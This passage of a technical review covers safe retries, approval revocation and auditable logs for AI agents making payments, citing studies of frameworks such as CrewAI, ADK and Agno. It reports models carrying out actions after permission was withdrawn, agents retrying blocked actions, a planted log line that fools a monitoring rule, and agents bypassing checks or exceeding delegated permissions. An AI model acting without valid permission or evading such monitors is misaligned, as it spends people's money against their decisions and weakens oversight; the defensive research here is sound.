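A stable key helps only if the harness still has it after a crash. Suppose the harness sends Dana's payment and crashes before recording anything. When it restarts, it finds an unused approval and no sign of an attempt, so it sends the payment again, possibly with a different key. If it records the request before sending it, a crash may leave a record of a request that was never sent. Someone then has to check what happened, but the harness won't treat a completed payment as one it hasn't tried.

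*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that run across several machines. The software must save a dispatch record in durable storage before it sends any part of the request. If there is no dispatch record after a crash, nothing went out, and the system can safely cancel the attempt. If there is a dispatch record but no receipt from the service, the outcome is unknown. When the system later investigates, it opens a new attempt with its own number but keeps the identifier of the original operation. An auditor can then see that three attempts belong to the same payment.

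Li, Wang and colleagues specified this part of PACE but didn't include it in the system they tested. Song Xu tested a similar design in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026). Xu deliberately crashed a test system at chosen points and compared its logs with a separate record of what had happened at the target. The full system saved a record before acting, sent a stable key, and queried the target about unfinished actions after a crash. It never repeated an effect in 200 crash and replay cases, while each of three simpler versions repeated an effect in 117.

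Removing individual parts showed what each contributed. Without the record of pending and completed actions, the target's own checks still prevented duplicates, but none of the 170 effects in one comparison had a final entry in the system's ledger, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed them. When Song Xu kept the record but turned off the step that queries the target about what happened, the outcome was unclear after all 100 crashes that followed an effect. A key can therefore prevent a second payment without showing whether the first one went through.

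The full system handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the least protected version. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when Song Xu made the evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. For invoices, the slower speed is usually acceptable, but staff would need a way to deal with unresolved payments. The test actions were alerts, tickets and case updates on a controlled target, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how real payment services behave.

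### Revocation while the outcome is unknown

Suppose the payment request times out on Wednesday and Dana withdraws her approval on Thursday. CapLease allows revocation only while a use is in the Issued state. If the agent has already moved it to Prepared, recovery continues with the existing key. This prevents a duplicate payment, but the service could still make a payment that Dana no longer wants. If the original request never reached the service, it won't recognise the key and will pay when the harness resends the request.

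Under Zhou and Zhang's rule, revocation blocks the retry and the company asks the service about the original request, which is better for Dana. But if the service has no record of the key, the original request may still be in transit, and a payment could still follow. A payment service could remove this uncertainty by letting the company cancel a key and then refusing any request that carries that key.

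The deadline creates the same problem. CapLease checks an approval's validity period before it prepares a use, so an attempt prepared at 16:58 on Friday could lead to a retry at 17:05. If the service paid at 16:58, the retry only retrieves the result. Otherwise, the retry makes a payment that Dana's approval no longer covers. Once an approval has expired, the harness should therefore check the outcome of the earlier request instead of resending it.

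The company may want to replace an approval that gets stuck this way. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proposes that neither a timeout nor a missing receipt should release an authorization that a request has reserved. The issuer may accept a replacement only after it has reliable proof that the earlier attempt ended and released its reservation. This could leave an invoice unpaid for a long time if the service never answers, but replacing the approval without that proof would risk paying the invoice twice.

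### Payment mandates used more than once

The same weakness can affect AP2's signed payment mandates. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay compared two programs for checking mandates in a simulation (*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, 2026). One checked the signature and expiry time, which the researchers took to be what the AP2 specification required in February 2026. It stopped none of the attempts to reuse a mandate.

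Their own program added two checks. It accepted the one-time number in each mandate only once, and it compared the task, agent, merchant and permitted action with those in the mandate. With both checks, it stopped every attempt. The one-time number alone prevented a second use in the same setting, but not redirection of an unused mandate to a different merchant. The comparison alone prevented redirection but allowed the same purchase to go through twice.

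A perfect score isn't surprising, because the attacks broke exactly the rules the program enforced. The study does show that a valid signature and expiry time don't limit how often a merchant accepts a mandate. It also reports a small overhead of about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions a second.

The storage results need more caution. Lan and colleagues found that the list of used numbers stopped growing once they kept each number for longer than the test lasted, and concluded that its size depends on peak activity, not the total number of transactions. But the test lasted only ten seconds, so the list couldn't have grown after that. To protect an approval like Dana's, a service would have to remember the number until Friday, and the list would keep growing until then.

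Using a number only once also doesn't help an honest agent recover from a lost payment request. The program marks the number as used before it forwards the payment, so if the request then gets lost, the program rejects a genuine retry as a replay and the invoice stays unpaid. CapLease handles this better because it treats the retry as a continuation of the same use.

### When a retry needs a new approval

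Liu and colleagues give a rule for when a retry is justified. Either the service must guarantee that the same request with the same key won't take effect twice, or there must be proof that the first attempt ended without taking effect and can't take effect later. A lookup that finds no payment meets neither condition, because the payment may still be in transit. By this rule, a retry can be unjustified even if it causes no harm.

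The rule covers duplicates but not the approval's other limits. For Dana's invoice, the two together give the following:

| Situation | Does Dana's approval cover another attempt? | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Same payment, and the service still remembers the key | Yes, until the deadline | Send the request again with the same key |
| Proof that the first attempt ended without paying | Yes, until the deadline | Try again; the one permitted payment is still unused |
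| Outcome unknown, and the key is missing or too old | Not safely | Ask the service and wait for an answer |
| Different account, amount or invoice | No | Settle the first attempt, then ask Dana |
| Approval expired or withdrawn | No | Ask about the first attempt, and seek a new approval only if it didn't pay |
| Service refused the request for lack of permission | No | Report the refusal and don't retry automatically |

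The last row follows *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents that treats a missing reply differently from an explicit refusal. If an operation that changes something times out, the software checks its status using the original request's identifier. The design doesn't allow automatic retries after authorization errors, because the service has already refused the request.

Ordinary code should apply these rules, because a model's decision can depend on details that have nothing to do with the payment. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues changed only the order of the possible actions in a prompt that didn't explain how reliable the lookup was. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first.

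Asking Dana again can also be unsafe. If the harness shows her "Pay Harbor Paper $500?" after a timeout, she may think she is confirming the payment she approved on Wednesday. But in a system like CapLease, her second click is a new confirmation event with its own record and key, and it authorizes another $500 payment. The screen should therefore state that the first payment may already have gone through, and the harness should ask for a new approval only after it has determined what happened to that payment.

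## Experiments on approval and rejection: does the decision control the action?

The retry rules assume that the software acts on Dana's decision, paying the invoice if she approves it and not paying it if she refuses. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on three models, several agent frameworks and 100 public workflows. The models nearly always followed the decision. Most of the failures were ordinary faults in the software around the models, and one framework stored approvals but never ran half of the approved actions.

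### Two tests

Deng and colleagues apply two tests once a person has decided. Refusal safety requires that a rejected action never happens, even if the system later undoes it. Authorization completeness requires the system to finish every approved action within a set number of turns, provided that the action is still possible, its conditions still hold and nobody has withdrawn the approval. At any moment, the work the system still has to do is

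pending = approved in the latest decision − confirmed complete

If Dana approves Harbor Paper's invoice and rejects another supplier's, the system has to pay Harbor Paper and must not pay the other supplier.

Either test is easy to pass alone. Deng and colleagues used two programs as baselines, one that never acted and one that always did. The first carried out none of the 100 rejected or 100 approved actions, and the second carried out all 200.

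Each case therefore runs twice from the same starting state, once with Approve and once with Reject. If a payment goes through only after Approve, the decision controlled it. If it goes through both times, the system ignored the decision. If it never goes through, the Reject run proves little, because the payment may have been impossible anyway. When a model left an approved action undone, the researchers carried it out on a separate copy of the data to check that it was possible.

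They took the outcome from the business records instead of the agent's closing message, which can be wrong, as Li's retry experiments showed. Business records can also mislead a tester who doesn't compare them with the decision. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, withdrew permission when agents were about to make their first change in three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard benchmark. Four of the five models still made the change in all three tasks. The benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

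### Results by layer

Deng and colleagues looked for failures in the model that proposes an action, the harness that pauses and resumes it, and workflows, which are sequences of steps laid out in advance.

| Layer | Software tested | Approved actions left undone | Actions carried out against the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
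| Harness | CrewAI 1.15.37 | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Harness | Google ADK 2.14.0, with both approvals in one message | One of two actions, in all 3 tasks with each model | None reported |
| Harness | Agno 3.1.12, when a condition no longer held | Not the point of this test | 4 of 4 with each model |
| Workflow | Public n8n workflows, on version 2.43.5 | Not counted | 4 of 59 |

The models handled shop orders, including cancellations, exchanges and address changes. In five of the seven unfinished cases, the model asked the customer again about something the customer had already approved. One of these questions was reasonable, because the exchange involved a price difference. In one of the other two cases, the model confused the address on the customer's profile with the one on an order. In the other, the model forgot an approved exchange later in the conversation.

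A larger set of 3,300 approvals gave almost the same result, with 97.9% completed. Changing the prompt may help, but the comparisons covered only 30 tasks and none of the differences was statistically reliable. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 142 of 150 runs with the original prompt and all 150 when the prompt restated exactly what the customer had approved. All three models completed every run when given a running list of approved and completed work.

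No model carried out a rejected action, which is reassuring, although 100 cases per model can't rule out a true rate of up to 3.7%. Deng and colleagues also tested pressures that might lead a model to go ahead despite a rejection, such as an urgent shipment or an earlier, broader consent. All three models stopped the rejected action and completed the approved one in every case.

### How frameworks lost approved work

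CrewAI is an open-source framework for building agents out of connected steps, called flows. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* explains that a flow can save its state and stop when it needs a person's decision. When the decision arrives, the program loads the saved flow and resumes it.

The fault affects flows in which parallel branches meet again, or in which a step chooses the route. Suppose one branch checks Harbor Paper's bank details while another waits for Dana's approval, and the payment needs both. The check finishes, the flow pauses, and Dana approves. After the restart, the flow still has the result of the check and her approval, but it no longer has a record that a step was waiting for them, so it never schedules the payment.

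In the tests, CrewAI failed to carry out exactly half of the approved actions. The count was the same with GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which suggests that the outcome depended on the arrangement of the steps, not chance. Deng and colleagues repaired a copy of the source code so that a resumed flow kept track of which branches it was waiting for and finished processing the connected steps. The repaired copy carried out all 672 approved actions. They made both changes together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

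An auditor could easily miss this failure. CrewAI's documentation suggests building an audit log from the flow's feedback history that lists the name of the step, the outcome, the person's comment and the time. For a lost payment, this log would show that someone approved it, but not that the payment was never made. The standard feedback entry also has no field for the approver's identity, although developers can add extra data.

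The recorded outcome may be a language model's interpretation of the person's comment. If a flow offers several routes, the model sorts the comment into a category such as "approved" or "rejected". The developer can set a default for an empty reply, and the documentation recommends a safe one, such as "needs revision". But one of its examples defaults to "approved", so pressing Enter without typing anything would publish the content.

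The fault in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) occurs when an agent asks for two confirmations at once. In each of three tasks, the agent proposed two cancellations, and the tester approved both. ADK carried out both when the approvals arrived one after the other or in separate messages, but only one when a single message contained both approvals. The records contained two requests and two approvals, so ADK must have lost the other cancellation when it processed the combined reply.

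Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* labels the feature experimental and tells developers to give each reply the ID of the request it answers. Until Google fixes the fault, developers can avoid it by sending each approval separately. Comparable runs with the same kinds of proposals on two other frameworks, OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph, lost nothing, so parallel approvals don't inevitably cause the fault.

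### How workflows ignored a rejection

People use n8n to build automated workflows by connecting steps in a diagram. From an archive of 5,606 public workflows, Deng and colleagues selected 100 with approval paths they could interpret. They could compare Approve and Reject in 59 of them. Most of the others didn't run to the end in the test setup. After Reject, 55 of the 59 held back the action and four carried it out.

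Three of these four workflows never checked whether the answer was "approve" or "decline". n8n's *Approvals*, which describes approval requests sent through Slack, explains that the workflow resumes as soon as someone responds, so the builder has to add a step that treats "decline" differently from "approve". Without that step, the request only pauses the workflow. The three workflows went on to send a reply to a customer, queue a video for production and publish a social media post.

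The fourth workflow did check the answer and followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed it.

All four workflows contained an approval step, so a reviewer who checked only that the step existed would have passed them. Their logs could even include the name of the person who declined. Testing both approval and rejection exposed the fault. Deng and colleagues have published a tool that searches n8n workflows for approval answers that no step checks.

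The experiments also suggest a way to find where a decision got lost. An investigator can compare the decision with the model's proposed call, then with what the harness sent, and finally with the business records. If the model never proposed an approved action, the fault is probably in the model or in what it received. If the model proposed the action but the harness never sent it, as in CrewAI and ADK, the fault is in the harness.

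### What the counts measure

None of these figures is an estimate of how often such failures occur in use. Deng and colleagues chose the shop cases for their risk, and the 1,344 CrewAI runs repeat only 42 source tasks involving 20 customers. The ADK result comes from three tasks. The workflow sample has a failure rate of 6.8% (confidence interval 2.7% to 16.2%), but it consists of published examples with readable approval paths, not a random sample of the workflows companies run.

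The experiments give much stronger evidence that the faults exist, because the CrewAI and ADK failures recurred under known conditions and disappeared when the researchers changed the relevant code or the way they sent replies. But the results apply only to the versions tested. CrewAI (2026) lists version 1.15.15 under 11 August, and by November the researchers had tested 1.15.37. A company should rerun the paired test on its own version and again after each update.

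### A transfer approved on a condition

In another experiment, Deng and colleagues changed the facts between approval and action. They used Agno, a framework that can pause for a person's confirmation before it runs a tool. A bank customer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Before the agent resumed, another authorized payment used part of the money.

With invented figures, the case works like this:

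1. The account holds $1,600. Dana approves a $500 transfer if at least $1,000 will remain. At this point, $1,100 would remain.
2. Another authorized payment of $300 settles, leaving $1,300.
3. The harness resumes and finds the confirmed transfer. It sends the $500, leaving $800.

The transfer should have stopped at the third step, but it went through in all four relevant runs with each model. Both payments were permitted when someone approved them. The error was treating Dana's conditional approval as permanent.

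In a related test, the customer withdrew one transfer and approved another in the message that resumed the agent. Agno executed the withdrawn transfer before it processed the message. The harness therefore has to cancel the stored confirmation as well as save Dana's new instruction in the conversation.

### Checking the approval when the action runs

Some conditions can end an approval before its deadline, and the software has to check them when it acts. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a design that makes the action depend on a stored approval. It records the decision in an append-only ledger, along with the evidence the reviewer saw and a hash of the exact item approved. A small program called an adapter holds the only credential for the outside service, and it acts only if four conditions hold:

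- The run passed through an approval step that the policy requires for the route it took.
- The decision belongs to the policy version and ledger position that the system fixed when the task began.
- The action matches what the reviewer approved, including any edits.
- If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, that decision or rule is valid for the current case, and the ledger contains a new record of its use.

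If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. This would probably have stopped the three n8n workflows that never checked the answer, as long as they had no other way to reach the outside service. An agent that holds its own credential can bypass the adapter. The design also can't recover an approval that CrewAI has lost, because the adapter can't detect a request that never arrives.

It wouldn't necessarily stop the bank transfer either. The amount, recipient and policy haven't changed, so all four conditions can hold even though the balance is now too low. Bindschaedler and colleagues preserve the evidence behind the decision so an auditor can reconstruct it later, but they don't promise to track changes in outside systems. A company would have to add a check of the current balance.

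Their evidence also comes only from tests without a live deployment. Their plan checker sorted 999 artificial workflows correctly, and they rebuilt approval records from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. For writing suggestions, reusing the previous decision whenever the context matched exactly would have avoided 72% of reviews. But in about 38% of those cases the person had decided differently from the previous decision, so the matched context evidently left out something that mattered to them.

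### Checking the facts behind the approval

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on whether the facts behind a decision have changed. Its controller stores those facts, such as the account balance and the required reserve. If one of them changes, the permission lapses and the controller evaluates the action again. In the paper's example, an insurance agent approves a $4,800 claim under a rule that requires senior approval for claims of $5,000 or more. A new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200, so the controller holds the payment for a senior reviewer.

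The researchers tested the controller on 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals later became invalid. The controller stopped 14 of these actions in time. In the remaining case, the facts changed after the action had gone out, so the controller had to compensate for the result. The comparison program, which was designed never to recheck approvals, carried out all 15 actions. The test therefore shows that the controller follows its specification, but not that it works better than a simple balance check just before payment. The added safety also made more work for people, as the number of proposed actions referred to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43.

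The timing of the check also matters. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen types of operation on a real database. Some programs read the data, checked it and then made the change in a separate step. When the researchers altered the data between the check and the change, these programs made unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as programs with no check. With more natural timing, the gap was so short that the rate never exceeded 0.2%.

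Making the condition part of the change closes the gap. For Dana's transfer, the company would instruct the bank to send $500 only if at least $1,000 remains afterwards, and the bank would let no other payment through between the check and the transfer. If the bank doesn't support such an instruction, the company can check the balance first and accept the small risk that another payment goes through in between.

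### Which changes should stop a payment

Most changes to an account record don't affect whether an approved action should go ahead, though a cautious system could cancel the approval after any change. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to refund 80. The agent can go ahead if its limit changes to 90, but it has to stop if the limit changes to 50 or if someone has already issued the refund.

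Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring this distinction. A check that stopped at any change in the record's version number blocked 80% of the harmless changes in their test. A check of the actual conditions blocked none of the harmless changes, and it blocked every unsafe change that its conditions covered. But it missed all five hazards the researchers added that the conditions didn't include, such as a grant of access after its approval had expired.

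The approval record therefore has to include Dana's reserve in a form that code can check. If it appears only in a comment, the harness may check the payee, amount and deadline correctly and still make the transfer.

### When two payments need the same money

Stopping Dana's transfer prevents the overspend but wastes her approval. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, compared checking again with reserving the money in advance. In tests where another transfer competed for the same budget during the wait, checking again invalidated every pending approval. Reserving the money preserved all of them, because the system refused the competing transfer instead.

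In the example, the company would set aside $500 for the transfer and $1,000 for the reserve while Dana decides. That would leave only $100 of the $1,600 in the account, so the system would refuse the other payment of $300. This is sensible if Dana's transfer matters more, but not if the $300 is someone's wages. A reservation also ties up money while the system waits for her, so it should have a time limit. Even with a reservation, the harness should check the transfer before sending it, because other conditions may have changed.

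### Why the model shouldn't do the checking

Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands software kit run approved actions without checking whether the approval or the outside facts have changed, leaving those checks to others. A developer might hope that the model would detect such changes, particularly if its instructions say that the approval and the facts must still hold.

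Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models. When something changed without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the task without valid permission in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. These figures include changes that the models had no way to discover. In 14 of the 36 runs, the models' tools could have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. When the system notified them of the change, the totals fell to 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two weakest models improved less, partly because one of them often sent the action before a notice could arrive.

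The harness or the receiving service therefore has to make the check, and it should also explain any refusal. Zheng and colleagues tested how four small open models responded when the system blocked an unsafe action. When the system reported only that the record had changed and showed a possibly outdated copy, the models tried again 48% of the time. When it named the failed condition and gave the current value, they tried again less than 2% of the time. For Dana's transfer, the message should give the account's balance of $1,300 and explain that the transfer would leave $800, below the $1,000 she required. The agent can then ask her for a new decision instead of repeating the request.

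## Tests of audit logs: can an auditor reconstruct what happened?

Dana's decision, the harness's checks and the payment service's reply usually end up in different logs. An auditor who asks six months later whether Dana approved the $500 payment has to find the right entries, connect them, and check whether anyone has changed them since. Researchers have tested each of these steps, though mostly on benchmark runs and artificial logs, not on companies' own records.

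### Four logs for one payment

A practitioner's blog, tianpan.co, describes a typical arrangement. The chat application numbers each message, the harness numbers its requests, the tool numbers the calls it receives, and the outside service numbers its transactions. No log contains another log's numbers, so engineers have to match entries by user and approximate time. They can easily match the wrong entries if the agent tried Dana's payment three times in a minute.

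The blog recommends creating a single identifier when the user makes a request and having every system log it next to its own number. If the harness creates the identifier only when it first calls a tool, nothing connects that call to Dana's message. Ready-made client libraries can also drop the identifier, so developers have to test each connection. The identifier links every step of Dana's request, including the bank lookup. It doesn't replace the idempotency key, which marks a single payment.

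Somebody also has to maintain the combined record. According to the blog, each team usually maintains its own log and nobody maintains the connections between the logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. For Dana's invoice, that is her company.

Mismatched clocks and deletion schedules can also make it harder to reconstruct what happened. If two systems' clocks differ by 800 milliseconds, the log can show a tool's result before the call that produced it. In the blog's example, the company keeps harness logs for 14 days, chat logs for 30 and tool logs for 90. On day 15, an auditor could still read what the user asked for and what the tool did, but not what the agent decided in between. The company should copy all three logs into one record as soon as the action finishes,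 and keep that record for as long as an audit or the law might require it.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is developing common names for the contents of such logs. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. A typical run produces tens to a few hundred spans, according to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026). The names aren't final. The project moved its generative-AI conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

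The conventions include a field for the agent's unique identifier, but the identifier doesn't show whether anyone permitted the action. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, therefore treats permission information as a separate item that a log may lack.

### Missing approvals and timestamps

A shared identifier can't recover information that nobody recorded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible results of checking a log against a rule: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. If a log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't use it to determine whether the agent obeyed the rule "no payment without prior approval", however many entries it contains.

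In one example, an agent writes an email to a customer. A policy check blocks the first version, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the approval process or found a way around the policy.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well existing records support such rules. They took runs that three safety benchmarks had already recorded and reduced each to a list of events. They then passed the lists to MonPoly, a program that checks events against rules in formal logic. No agent ran during the test. The five basic rules covered deleting things, switching off protections, paying, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. All have the same form, shown here for deletions:

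□ ∀*a*. (destructive(*a*) → ♦ approved(*a*))

The symbol □ means "always", ∀*a* means "for every action *a*", and ♦ means "at some earlier point". The formula therefore requires that somebody has approved each deletion before the agent makes it. In one recorded run, the agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool to confirm the deletion and then deleted the entry. The monitor raised no alarm because it counted the confirmation call as an approval.

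Even with this generous definition, the monitor found almost no approvals:

| Benchmark | Runs or records | With an explicit approval | With real timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6,899 | 0 | 0 |
| STAC | 483 | 6 | 0 |
| R-Judge | 571 | 2 | 0 |

The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attack sequences in STAC. They also flagged 36 of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs (29.3%). When a log contains no approvals, the rule flags every risky action, so a payment that Dana approved looks the same as a theft. Without timestamps, no rule can check whether a payment came before Friday at 17:00.

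The benchmarks' design explains much of this. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. Kekatos and colleagues also examined τ-bench, where agents must ask customers before changing anything. In 1,039 of its 1,980 runs, the customer gave permission before the change. The counts therefore show that popular attack benchmarks are poorly suited to testing approval rules, but they don't measure how often companies fail to record approvals.

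Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source of the information, approval number, session number, state before, state after, and how far to trust the source. The harness has all this information when it makes the call. The list has no fields for the approval's expiry or use limit, so the approval number would have to link to Dana's full approval record.

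### Where the account number came from

Kekatos and colleagues also tried a narrower rule that flagged a payment only if the account hadn't appeared in earlier payment data. False alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, but the share of successful attacks detected also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

An attacker can exploit this rule by writing text that ends up in the log. The researchers planted a line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's account. The monitor then accepted the account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by accepting an account number only if it came in the reply to a lookup the agent had made. After that, the planted line never worked, and the rule detected as many attacks as before.

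The log of Dana's payment should therefore link each reply to the call that produced it. An entry with only the words "account ending 4821, from the bank register" isn't enough, since an email could contain the same words. The link doesn't help, though, if someone has compromised the bank register.

### Hash chains

Even a complete log is weak evidence if somebody can edit it unnoticed. Most agents write their logs to an ordinary file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenTelemetry's records also have no built-in protection against tampering.

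A hash chain makes many changes detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next one:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*d*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here the hash function *H* combines *d*ᵢ, the content of entry *i*, with the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a row of zeros. Three simplified entries for Dana's payment, with invented hashes, might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
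|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wednesday 10:14: Dana approves $500.00 to the account ending 4821, one payment | 0000… | a41f… |
| 2 | Wednesday 10:18: harness sends the payment request | a41f… | 5be0… |
| 3 | Wednesday 10:19: request times out, outcome unknown | 5be0… | 93d2… |

If someone changes the account in entry 1 to 7730, the entry's hash is no longer a41f…, so it doesn't match the value in entry 2. If someone deletes entry 2, entry 3 refers to a hash that no remaining entry has. Swapping two entries also breaks the links.

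*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which its log caught altered entries and forged signatures but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain of entries should be. If someone deletes the last of three entries, for example, the first two still form a valid chain.

A company that controls the whole store can also change entry 1 and recalculate every hash after it, which produces a valid chain with a false history. To detect this, an auditor needs something the company can't change, such as a copy of the hash 93d2… that the company sent to an outside party on Wednesday. Signing each entry stops anyone without the signing key from forging entries, but the company that runs the log usually has the key.

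### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward when an outsider needs to check only one entry. To connect Dana's approval with the last hash, the auditor would also have to process every later entry, and some may concern other suppliers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four entries with the hashes *m*₁ to *m*₄, the software calculates

*m*₁₂ = *H*(*m*₁ ‖ *m*₂)

*m*₃₄ = *H*(*m*₃ ‖ *m*₄)

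*M* = *H*(*m*₁₂ ‖ *m*₃₄)

The final value *M* is the root. To prove that entry 1 belongs to the tree, the company gives the auditor the entry along with *m*₂ and *m*₃₄. The auditor calculates *M* from these and compares it with a trusted copy, without seeing the content of the other three entries. The proof stays short as the log grows. It needs about 10 hashes for a thousand entries and 20 for a million.

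### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined a hash chain with Merkle trees. Their software records eight things about each action: what the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources of information, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the task. The approval record includes the approver's identity, the time and the prompt the person saw. The software doesn't record the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because reasoning records differ between models.

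In the main tests, every 100 events formed one Merkle tree. The recorder then linked each tree's root to the previous batch:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

It published *R*ₜ, but none of the events, on a blockchain, a public ledger that the company can't rewrite. The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table shows how often each version of the system detected the tampering.

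| Tampering | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two conflicting logs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event, but the Merkle tree caught them because the system had stored that event's hash when it closed the batch. The test used 10,000 events in batches of 100, so the last event completed a batch. The test therefore didn't show what happens to events in an unfinished batch.

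Conflicting logs are harder to detect because each is internally consistent. A company could show its bank a log with Dana's approval and show Dana a log without it, but the published root hash would match only one of them.

Most companies don't need a blockchain for their audit logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that parties who already trust the same timestamping service can use that service. A blockchain makes sense if the parties haven't agreed on a neutral third party. At the prices the researchers assumed, publishing roots for 100,000 events costs $2.30 on a cheaper network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

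The separate fields also made searching easier. In one test incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy field returned just that entry. The researchers invented the incidents and the queries, and they compared their system with a very basic log, so real investigators would probably gain less from separate fields.

### AEGIS

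*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents software that intercepts tool calls and allows them, blocks them or holds them for a person to review. The reviewer sees the tool's name and all its arguments. The software signs every record with the agent's key and links the records in a hash chain. It blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' collection, wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

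This is good evidence that checking and recording every call needn't slow an agent noticeably. It is weaker evidence about audits, because the evaluation measured blocking, speed and false alarms but didn't test attempts to alter the log. A signature from the agent's key also doesn't prove that Dana approved anything. Nian and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AEGIS, note that AEGIS records identify the program that made a call but not the full chain of parties that delegated the task.

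AEGIS waits five minutes for a reviewer. That suits someone watching a dashboard, but Dana may not open an invoice until the afternoon.

### Missing and false entries

Hashes can't reveal an event that never reached the log. The Flight Recorder and AEGIS record only calls that pass through them. If an agent can reach the payment service another way, a payment can be missing from the log even though the hash chain is valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove the software is unmodified, but they haven't built this, and it wouldn't rule out every bypass.

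When a log has no entry for an action, such as a payment, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the policy blocked it or the harness failed to record it. *MAS-Lab* (2026) removes this ambiguity by recording the policy decision even when no tool runs.

False entries are at least as serious. If the harness records "approved" when Dana clicked "reject", the chain protects the false entry just as it would a true one. An attacker who takes over the machine can also add false entries from then on, although a root published earlier still protects the older ones. Dana's own signature, as in some AP2 mandates, would be better evidence of her decision.

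When there are no logs, an auditor may have to work from the agents' output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can estimate which agent wrote it. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the method still attributed 22% to 24% of the text correctly, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. The method can't show whether anyone approved an action.

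### Recording what happens inside the harness

A log of tool calls can also miss the cause of a mistake. Suppose Dana tells the agent to use only the account ending 4821, and the harness later summarizes the conversation to save space. If the summary leaves out her instruction, the model may pay a different account, and the tool log would show the wrong payment but not the lost instruction.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore record eight points at which the harness moves or changes information, such as when it adds a tool's reply to the prompt, summarises a conversation, saves something to memory or hands a task to another agent. Each record contains the following:

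- the type of transfer, its time and the previous record's hash
- the program or person acting, the approval in force and how many times the agent has used it
- the inputs and outputs, with hashes and labels for their source and sensitivity
- the results of any checks, and any instructions that a summary should have kept
- for actions and returns to an earlier state, identifiers for the saved state on each system involved

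The researchers tested this on 240 controlled runs, half of them with an injected fault. There were 20 faults of each of six kinds:

- planted instructions with a false source
- summaries that dropped a restriction
- memories that lost the limits on a claim
- approvals that the agent reused after the harness restored an earlier state
- incomplete returns to an earlier state
- agents that exceeded their delegated permissions

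| Records available | Faults detected | False alarms on normal runs | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
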